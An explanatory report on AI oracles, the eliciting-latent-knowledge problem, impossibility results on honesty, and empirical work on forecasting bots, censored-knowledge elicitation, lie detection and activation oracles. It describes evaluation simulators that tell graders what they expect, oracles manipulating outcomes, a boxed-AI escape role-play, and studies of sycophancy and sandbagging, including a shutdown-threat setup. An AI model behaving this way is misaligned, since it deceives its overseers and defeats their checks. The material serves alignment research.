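# Risks of acting on predictions from truthful but non-agentic AI oracles

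## What a non-agentic oracle is and where harm could enter

An AI oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving the user to decide what to do with the answers. AI safety researchers have discussed oracles since the 2000s, mostly as a safer alternative to AI agents, which carry out tasks in the world on their own. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted many of the early arguments.

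People ask an oracle questions in order to act on the answers, so it affects the world through what they do. Its answers can therefore lead to harm, even though a system that only outputs words or numbers sounds safe.

### Oracles and agents

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has a preference for winning. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) has no preference if its training rewards only accurate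 probabilities, but it acquires one if its designers give one category twice the weight of another. On this account, a system needs all three properties to escape human control in the ways that worry safety researchers. The proposed oracle keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can only output probabilities.

A system whose only outlet is a text channel might still have goals of its own, so "non-agentic" means more than "only answers questions". Much of the older literature concerns such systems, and Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Oracle* notes that writers often assume an oracle is "boxed", meaning physically confined. Other definitions rule out goals. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines an oracle as a system that makes forecasts about the world and does not autonomously pursue goals.

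Oracles also differ in what people ask of them. *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) distinguishes advisors, question-answerers and predictors. An advisor gathers data and works out what its users ought to do, for example whether a town should evacuate. To do this well it would need to understand what people value, which makes a safe advisor about as hard to build as an AI that shares human values. A question-answerer answers a specific question, such as whether a dam is sound, though answering is hard to keep separate from advising. A predictor takes a body of data and returns probabilities for future events or observations, such as a 70 per cent chance that a river gauge will pass four metres tomorrow.

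None of these labels covers what people build around the oracle. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a user could write a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out each answer, and feeds the results back in as new data. The combination is an agent even if the oracle inside it has no goals. The decision-maker, meaning whoever or whatever acts on the answers, is then software.

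### Why people want one

A non-agentic oracle is attractive partly because it has no goals, and so no reason to resist the people who run it. An agent with badly chosen goals may have such a reason, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal.

The other part is the human who decides whether to act on the answer. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues that an oracle can affect the world only through its user. That user can check an answer, rephrase the question, or do nothing.

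Another argument for oracles is political. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. A safe oracle is therefore simpler to describe than a safe autonomous AI, though it may still be very hard to train a system to fit that description.

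### A short history of the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) raised an early objection to the recurring suggestion that a superintelligence could "just answer questions" and so would need no goals. Yudkowsky argues that answering a hard question already amounts to pursuing a goal, because the system has to pick a correct answer out of an enormous number of possible ones and, along the way, choose what to learn and how to reason. In his example, telling somebody the time seems to involve no goal only because the speaker forgets the earlier steps that made it possible, such as buying a watch and learning as a child to look at things.

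Yudkowsky also objected to confinement. An AI sealed in a box can still talk to its operators, and "human beings are not secure systems". Forbidding the AI any effect on the world apart from its answers would not help either, because a running computer always has other physical effects. He argued that building an oracle that worked as its proponents imagined would involve much of the difficulty they hoped to avoid, though he did not say that an oracle was impossible.

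Some of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and later defenders of oracles is about the word "goal". Yudkowsky counts the pressure towards correct answers as a goal, while Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a preference between states of the world. Someone can grant that an oracle searches hard for the right answer and still deny that it has any preference about what happens after it gives that answer. The remaining dispute is whether training can produce such a powerful search without also producing such a preference.

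*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first long treatment of the proposal, and cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unconfined AI. It reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, which the companion paper on risks and mitigation sorts into groups. Operators can limit what the oracle can do by isolating the hardware, resetting the system after each run, or allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They can verify a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it can't tell in advance which ones will be checked. They can also try to shape the system's motivations, which the companion paper considers the area with the most room for improvement.

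The same paper criticizes relying on boxing alone. It cites a role-play in which Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, persuaded three out of five human gatekeepers to release him, although each stood to win ten dollars by refusing. Five games between humans for small stakes are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they make it hard to treat a text channel as harmless.

Interest revived in 2025, when the leading AI companies had turned to building general-purpose agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a predictor trained to explain observations, and linked it to the Oxford work. Earlier researchers had mostly asked how to contain a finished superintelligence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead seek a training process that makes the system very unlikely to develop preferences.

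### Truthful and honest, observable and latent

Suppose a weather service runs an oracle and has a rain gauge in the town but none in the next valley. A farmer asks the oracle whether it rained in the valley last night. The oracle uses the town's gauge, the wind and a patchy radar image to estimate an 80 per cent probability that it did, and answers "yes".

The answer is truthful if it did rain in the valley. It is honest even if the valley stayed dry and the answer is false, because it reports the outcome to which the system assigns the highest probability. An oracle that puts the probability of rain at 80 per cent but answers "no" is dishonest, though its answer is truthful if the valley stayed dry.

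Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the definitions formally. Let Y be the fact in question and y the oracle's answer. The answer is truthful exactly when Y = y. It is honest exactly when, for every alternative answer y′,

P(Y = y | inputs) ≥ P(Y = y′ | inputs),

where P is the probability in the system's own model of the world. Truthfulness depends on the world alone, and honesty depends on the model as well. The authors prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose information is good enough to settle the question. Where the information is poor, as in the valley, skill cannot close the gap.

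A predictor would give the farmer an 80 per cent chance of rain. One night's weather cannot prove that figure wrong, so the service would have to collect many 80 per cent forecasts and check whether rain fell about 80 times in 100. The forecast is honest if the figure is the probability the system actually assigns.

Researchers disagree about whether to require truthfulness or honesty. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) prefer truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without first working out what an AI system believes. They also worry that a system held only to honesty could pass the test by coming to believe false statements that earn rewards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes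 to be true. An argument for honesty is that a system can always report its best guess, even though no system knows enough to be perfectly truthful.

Neither standard captures everything that people ordinarily mean by honesty. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an old example in which John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true and she believes it, but she also went on a date with him the night before, and her reply leads John to think she hasn't seen him.

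Rain at the town gauge is observable, at least while the gauge works, because the service can check it directly, whereas rain in the valley is latent because the service has no way to check it. Whether a fact is latent depends on who is asking and what instruments they have. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle turned a telescope on it in 1846. The distinction matters for training because developers can grade an answer directly against an observable fact but not against a latent one.

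Even at the gauge, the reading can differ from the actual rainfall. If leaves block the funnel, the gauge shows zero in a downpour. The staff can still observe the reading, but the rainfall is now latent for anyone who has only the gauge to go by. An oracle should therefore answer zero when asked for the reading, but not when asked how much rain fell.

### From a question to its outcome

People can misuse an oracle, for instance by asking it to help design a weapon, and a true answer would help them do the harm they intend. Bengio and colleagues rely on access controls, law and technical safeguards to address misuse. Cases in which everyone involved means well are harder for the oracle proposal.

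Suppose the weather service has trained its oracle on years of past weather, scoring its answers against gauge readings. One evening the town's flood officer asks whether the river will overflow overnight, and the oracle answers that it almost certainly will not. The officer decides not to evacuate the town, which may or may not flood by morning.

Harm can occur when **the answer is false**. The river's level depends on rain in the valley, which has no gauge, so nobody could check the oracle's answers about that rain during training. An oracle that did well on gauged sites could still be wrong about the valley. Without a gauge there, the officer may be unable to notice an error before the water arrives.

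Harm can also enter when **the answer is true but acting on it goes wrong**. Suppose the officer has several flood plans, asks what the gauge at the bridge will show under each, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted reading. The prediction is correct, but the plan keeps water away from the bridge by sending it through the streets. Or suppose the officer publishes an accurate forecast of a safe night, so the volunteers who would have closed the flood barrier stay at home and the river floods the town. The forecast correctly described what would have happened if nobody had heard it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists the potential for advice to change the outcome it was meant to inform among the basic problems with oracle predictions.

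The remaining possibility is that **the answer was chosen for its effect**. Suppose a flood warning would lead the operators of an upstream dam to release water early, making the river rise as forecast, while a forecast of a quiet night would lead them to hold the water back, keeping the river low. Either forecast would come true if issued. If training has produced a system that selects between them by what each would bring about, the system is engaging in manipulation, which means choosing an answer for its effect on people or events when the task was to report what is true. Manipulation does not require a false statement, so the officer could check the forecast against the river the next morning and find nothing wrong.

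## Why correct training answers need not produce a truthful oracle

Training an oracle on questions with known answers may not make it truthful about other questions, even if every grade is correct. Developers can grade it only on questions whose answers they already know, so it can earn a perfect score by learning what its graders believe instead of what is true.

### Attaching a reporter to a predictor

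*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, framed this worry as a training problem, usually shortened to ELK. Its example is a camera watching a diamond in a vault, but the weather service's rain gauge poses the same problem.

Suppose the service trains a neural network to predict the gauge's readings from wind, temperature, radar and the state of the nearby trees. With enough data, the network learns that the gauge will read zero on some stormy autumn nights because a leaf will block the funnel. If it ignored the leaf, it would predict a high reading on those nights, so somewhere in its computation it must distinguish the rain that falls from the rain the gauge records. But the network outputs only a predicted gauge reading, and the flood officer wants to know how much rain will fall.

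The developers therefore add a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "How much rain fell last night?" To train it, the staff write answers for nights when they are sure what happened. They hope that the reporter will learn to report what the predictor has inferred, and keep doing so on nights when the staff don't know that the gauge has failed. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible, but they looked for an argument that the method could not fail.

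### Two reporters with the same score

Training might produce an honest reporter. It finds the predictor's estimate of the rain and translates it into words, so Christiano and colleagues call it a direct translator. Or training might produce a reporter that ignores the estimate, takes the predicted gauge reading, and works out what the staff would conclude from it. This second reporter is an evaluation simulator: it gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct, whether or not that answer is true. (Christiano and colleagues call it a human simulator.)

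On an ordinary night, 20 millimetres of rain fall, the gauge shows 20, and the staff conclude that 20 fell. Both reporters answer 20. On another night, 20 millimetres fall again, but leaves cover the gauge and it shows zero. The staff see the leaves, measure the water in a nearby bucket and conclude that 20 millimetres fell. Both reporters still answer 20, so adding examples of faulty gauges to the training data does not distinguish the two reporters if the staff can spot the fault.

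The two reporters give different answers when the staff cannot see the leaf. If 20 millimetres of rain fall but the gauge shows zero, the staff conclude that the night was dry. The honest reporter answers 20 and the evaluation simulator answers zero. The service cannot train on correct answers for such nights, because nobody knew that the gauge had failed. On the nights it can use, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

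A mistake in the training answers makes the problem worse because it favors the evaluation simulator over the honest reporter. If the data include one hidden leaf with the answer "no rain", the evaluation simulator matches that answer and the honest reporter does not. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with a long list of answers marked right or wrong, one of them incorrectly. The rule "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" fits every mark, including the incorrect one that "tell the truth" fails to match. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside because they could see plausible ways to remove them and the difficulty remains without them.

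The simulator also needs no unusual ability. Any reporter that answers questions in ordinary language has to learn how people use words such as "rain" and "blocked", and that knowledge is much of what it needs to predict what people will say.

### Better training data

Someone better informed might be able to label the hard cases that the staff cannot. Christiano and colleagues examined such remedies as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a conceivable situation in which the method yields the wrong reporter. A method fails if even one counterexample survives, however unlikely that situation is. They chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another.

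The builder might have a trusted person secretly tamper with the sensors and then write the training answer. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but a reporter could instead simulate an ideally thorough observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover, and the tampering exploits one of them. An ordinary observer might check three others and notice nothing wrong, while a reporter that simulates someone checking all hundred would answer correctly. That reporter would pass training but still fail when the tampering relies on a fact about electronics that no human knows.

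The builder could also have AI assistants teach the evaluators everything the predictor has learned. The breaker replies that this may take far more computing power than training the predictor did. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If computing power is limited, the evaluators would still know less than the predictor.

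A more radical proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, even one that no human science would have reached. That model may lack the concepts "diamond" and "rain", and people could then use it to predict sensor readings but not to answer the questions they care about.

This last counterexample leads to what Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a system describes the world. The task is to find how the predictor's concepts correspond to human ones. Christiano and colleagues represent the human and the predictor each as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with a probability for each dependence. The human network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of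 the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and see which human category its position falls under.

Other mismatches would be harder. A predictor might forecast events from regularities in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The authors worried most about messy differences that people could not recognise as abstractions. They wanted correct answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, but could not guarantee them. They did not ask for answers to philosophical puzzles, such as when a repaired ship stops being the same ship.

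### The impossibility theorems

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem using causal influence diagrams, a tool that Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to work out what a training objective rewards. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow into a decision marks information available when the decision is made, and any other arrow means that one thing influences another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had already applied the method to question-answering systems.

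Friedl and colleagues diagram a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to answer a question, such as whether the sun was shining. Sunshine influences the measurements, the measurements and the question influence the answer, and the answer and the measurements determine the reward. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward because the developers don't observe sunshine.

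The diagram can also represent changed circumstances. The reports might start coming from a hotter country, so that the average temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Each is a distributional shift, a change in how probable different values of some variable are. The paper calls a system robustly capable on a set of such distributions if it answers optimally on all of them. For example, if a second station's wind gauge determines the reward, a robustly capable system told about the jam will stop repeating "no wind".

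The earlier definitions of truthfulness and honesty need two such diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the system represents it.

According to Theorem 4.1, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is truthful exactly when it is honest. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the need for both conditions with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, a referee who trusts them will occasionally make an honest mistake because he lacks better information. Another referee gets good enough information from perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

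The proof builds on Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, who showed that a system which performs well under a large set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Let δ be the system's regret, meaning the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The errors in its probabilities shrink in proportion to δ. If the information settles the question, the true model gives the right answer y* a probability of 1, so for some constant C the system's own probability satisfies

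P(Y = y* | inputs) ≥ 1 − Cδ.

When Cδ is below one half, the right answer is more probable than all the others combined, so an oracle that reports its best guess tells the truth. Developers who can reward true answers therefore also reward honest ones. But in practice an evaluator assigns the reward, and the evaluator may be wrong.

Theorem 5.1 shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. For example, an engineer who always approves code from a famous library makes learnable mistakes whenever that library has a bug. Occasionally pressing the wrong button is not a learnable mistake, because the system cannot predict such slips and may still do best by being honest. Training rewards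 answers that match the evaluator's, so where mistakes are learnable, an optimal system gives the evaluator's answer even when its own model makes another answer more probable.

Theorem 5.2 shows that a risk remains even when training contains no mistakes. In the main example, developers use an engineer's verdicts to train a system to judge whether code is correct. During training, the engineer sees only code that she can judge perfectly. Later, the system has to judge code in which someone has hidden a flaw too subtle for her to find.

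| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: sound | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Training: visible bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Later: hidden flaw | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |

Write Y for whether the code is correct, E for the engineer's verdict and D for the system's answer. Two different goals fit the training rows of the table:

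- U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the system observes, and 0 otherwise.
- Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

On the training code, E always equals the best guess about Y, so the same answers are optimal for both U and Ũ. On the code with the hidden flaw, an answer that scores 1 on U scores 0 on Ũ, and vice versa. A system that is optimal for Ũ everywhere will perform perfectly in training and then approve the flawed code. If the training process may produce any system that is robustly capable in training, it may produce this one.

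Like the operator who tampers with the camera, the developers could plant some hidden flaws themselves and label them correctly. Training would then cover more situations, but the theorem still applies if there is even one situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong.

### What the theorems assume

The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 follows almost immediately from a strong premise, that the training process is indifferent between robustly capable systems. Friedl and colleagues call a process indifferent between two systems if, for all its developers know, it might output either. They state the result more broadly in the abstract, as ruling out any strategy based on feedback about behaviour that produces honesty with certainty. But such feedback does not by itself make a training process indifferent, because the network's architecture, starting parameters and training algorithm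 could all favour one of two systems that behave identically in training. The theorem would not apply to developers with good reason to believe that their process favours honest systems.

The theorem also does not give the probability that training yields the evaluation simulator, which could be close to zero. The argument does establish that developers cannot determine which system they have from a perfect score on questions the evaluator can judge. The weather service could test its reporter on another thousand clean gauges and still not learn what it would report when a gauge has a hidden leaf in it.

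Another assumption is that people and the system share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This leaves out ontology identification. Without this assumption, the problem would be harder, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the system's model corresponds to what the question asks about.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. A flood forecast that leads people to open a dam violates that assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the underlying result about world models to systems whose actions change their surroundings, which Friedl and colleagues regard as a partial generalisation. Theorem 5.2 does not depend on this assumption, because its proof requires only that a capable evaluation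 simulator is possible.

The formal definition of honesty covers single assertions such as "the sun was shining", but a predictor outputs probabilities. Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty, because developers still cannot grade a forecast of rain in a valley with no rain gauge.

Friedl and colleagues use "agent" only for a system that selects a way of answering for each set of circumstances. They state that their results apply equally to non-agentic systems and name Scientist AI as an example. The argument does not depend on the system wanting anything, since an evaluation simulator may simply be a network that has learned the wrong function. It is less clear whether Scientist AI's training meets the premises of Theorem 5.2, because people do not grade its answers one by one. However, Bengio and colleagues concede that their design has not fully resolved ELK.

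Theorem 5.2 also assumes that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead uses peer prediction, which scores models' answers using the answers of other models. Developers then pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each question and train a model on these pairs. The paper proves that, under its conditions, the scores give models an incentive to report their beliefs truthfully and penalise answers that leave information out.

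A good incentive during training does not quite meet the requirements of ELK. Friedl and colleagues compare it with a well-designed auction, in which bidders benefit from honesty because the winner receives the object. An oracle in use receives no reward for its answer, so training must already have made it honest in general. Some other goal might earn the same peer-prediction scores in training but lead to different answers later, and Friedl and colleagues' general lemma about such pairs of goals would apply here too.

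### Favouring the honest reporter by its structure

If two reporters behave identically in training, developers might choose between them by how they work internally. A regulariser is an extra training penalty that is larger for some networks than for others, even when their answers are equally good. Christiano and colleagues looked for a regulariser that would penalise the evaluation simulator more heavily.

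Penalising complexity could make training favour the honest reporter over the simulator, but this may stop working as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the honest reporter needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the dictionary may grow with the predictor. For example, if a predictor represents a room in terms of physical fields, the reporter must get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to bodies before it can say how many people are in the room. Once the dictionary is longer than the model of human reasoning, the penalty favours the simulator.

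Penalising computing time runs into a similar problem, though here the honest reporter has an advantage that could last. It can reuse the predictor's inferences about what happened, whereas the simulator has to reason through the human model from scratch. The advantage disappears if the training questions are easy to reason about. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever set of questions that would keep the simulator's reasoning slow.

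They also tried to exploit the order in which the predictor computes things. It must work out whether a robber takes the diamond before it can finish predicting the video, so a reporter that waits for the video looks suspicious. But the predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond forever, then steal the real one only if he can do so undetected. After he tampers with the camera, it is certain that nobody watching will notice a theft, but not yet certain that there will be one. A reporter trained to answer early can answer "safe" at that point.

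Another penalty targets reporters that work with too many different predictors. The simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with almost any predictor, whereas a dictionary for translating one predictor's internal state should work only with that predictor. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. A translator who still produces fluent English is making it up. The breaker responds with a simulator that first checks whether it is connected to the expected predictor and outputs nonsense if it is not. That check can be simple when the predictor has a short description, as a vast simulation of atoms obeying a few physical laws would.

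Finally, evaluators could compare answers across many cases. If two nights are almost identical and the reporter mentions a blocked gauge only on the night when people could have seen it, something is wrong. But a reporter could learn to pass such checks by producing stories that look consistent to people. The paper describes this argument as "very far from watertight", though, and suggests that some consistency check might make honesty the easier strategy.

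The Alignment Research Center then invited outsiders to propose solutions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that made the known cases difficult, which entrants had to address. According to its *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals and awarded prizes to 32 of them. To win, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples already published.

One winning idea was to require continuity in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in much the same way. The simulator reports a theft nine times, then abruptly switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. The centre replied that honest translation could be discontinuous too,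 because the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but greatly changes what it describes.

Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. But a reporter could hide useful information in the wording of false answers.

These counterexamples describe possible situations but give no evidence that they occur. Several require a predictor whose concepts are so remote from human ones that translating them is harder than simulating a person. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives some reason to expect the concepts to be closer than that. It cites apparent representations of human concepts in today's neural networks and signs that different networks converge on similar internal representations. It also studies the conditions under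 which concepts are guaranteed to translate from one system to another. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalizes such translations as linear maps between the features two models use.

If the dictionary turns out to be short, a complexity penalty may well favor the honest reporter. But even if a good dictionary exists, training still has to find it, and could produce the evaluation simulator instead, however well the concepts match.

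### Reading the predictor's internals

The Alignment Research Center suspected that better data would not be enough and that developers would probably have to "open up the black box" by using a training signal that depends on the network's structure as well as its answers. The impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues does not cover such a signal, because the signal could distinguish two systems that behave alike.

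A simple version would search the network for the place where it represents last night's rain and read the value there. It is hard to know whether the search has found the right place. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the problem of telling a system's beliefs apart from its other representations. A network that predicts people well may represent both how much rain fell and how much the staff will think fell, even when 20 millimetres fell and the staff will think the night was dry. The two values agree on every night with a trustworthy label, so a search guided by the staff's labels could find either one.

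Developers need a further test to tell these reporters apart. In one prize-winning proposal, Abram Demski suggests looking at cause and effect. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, developers make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that would alter the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and ask the reporter further questions. The weather service might change the state until the reporter answers "no rain" instead of 20 millimetres. If the reporter had been reading the network's representation of the rain, it should now also say that the fields are dry. If it had been reading what the staff would conclude, it could still say that they are wet.

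## How well current models report what they know

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The evidence that language models answer honestly is much weaker. Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, but to test honesty they also have to establish what the model knew when it answered.

### Forecasting events that people can check

Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting contests, regularly compares AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A typical question in the spring 2026 round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In summer 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time (p = 0.935), so the result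 is effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The result depends on picking good bots, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, noted that a bot called laertes led on 20 August 2026 with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters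 on ForecastBench* (2026) that AI had likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records on the institute's own benchmark.

Most questions in these contests are about what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the remaining challenges conditional forecasts, such as how an election victory for the Democrats would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between flood plans needs conditional forecasts, which are harder to score because only one of the conditions comes about.

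We also can't use forecasting scores to tell an honest oracle from an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer it predicts the evaluator will mark correct. Metaculus scores forecasts against what happened, so both would score best by predicting events accurately. Their answers could differ only on questions that the evaluator might get wrong.

### Facts that models know but withhold

Experimenters usually test honesty by training a model to conceal something and then trying to elicit it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the Qwen3 models usually give false answers but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that they have the information and that training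 suppresses it.

The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. For comparison, they used more than 1,500 facts that an uncensored model supplied and a second model checked.

Three methods worked most reliably. The first dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" has just dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. The second placed 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of honesty about unrelated topics. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but none eliminated false answers.

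The censored models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model one of its answers and asked whether it was false, the model did nearly as well as an uncensored one.

Anthropic researchers found similar results in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, which covers five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent. When models classified their own statements as honest or dishonest, they scored 0.82 to 0.88 on AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

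Such simple methods recover an encouraging amount, but the censored facts are easy cases because people have written about them at length. A model can answer correctly by continuing the text as a well-informed writer would, and so could an evaluation simulator. The method with the "Unbiased AI" might therefore fail on a fact that no writer knows, even if the model has worked it out.

### Answers that please the user

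Sycophancy means bending an answer towards what the user wants to hear. FAR.AI, a research organisation, points out in *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) that developers often train models on human ratings and that people sometimes prefer untrue answers. A sycophantic model adapts its answers to the opinion of the person asking, much as an evaluation simulator adapts its answers to the expected verdict of its evaluator.

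Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured sycophancy as one of several kinds of lie, using about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They first asked a question neutrally to record the model's answer, then asked it again with a user who held a mistaken view. In the sycophancy settings, models contradicted their earlier answers less than about 32 per cent of the time. In the sandbagging settings, where models have a reason to underperform, every model lied in more than 76 per cent of cases. In one of these settings, the prompt tells a chess program that it will be shut down permanently if its rating passes 1200.

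The sycophancy figure is uncertain because a model can change its answer for reasons other than sycophancy. An unsure model may answer differently the second time by chance, and about half of such changes could happen to agree with the user. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck the labels with full information about each case, it changed roughly a quarter of them overall and 46 per cent in a variant that tests whether a model judges a message differently when the message appears to be its own.

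Larger models were not consistently more honest. Across all the settings, Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1 per cent of cases and a smaller Qwen3 model in 23.8 per cent. But the larger of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models lied in 41.7 per cent and the smaller in 25.6 per cent.

### Reading answers from a model's activations

Researchers have also tried to read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, instead of relying on its answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An activation oracle does much the same job as the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined attaching to a predictor.

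To insert an activation v into a question, the researchers put a placeholder in the text and change the oracle's own activation h at that point to

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

which adds v after scaling it to the length of h. They trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions at the start of a conversation, some asked yes-or-no questions about a passage, and others asked for the words before or after it. The source text supplied the correct answers.

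The researchers then tested the oracles on secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The activation oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

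Even with these gains, the oracle missed the secret word about four times in five. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, it also did worse than a method that needs no access to activations, in which the tester writes the start of a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and lets the model finish it. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low.

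In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracles activations from several layers of the network at once. The score on their own benchmark, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved oracles still frequently invented details. They can also succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, which reveals only what a reader of the text could have guessed.

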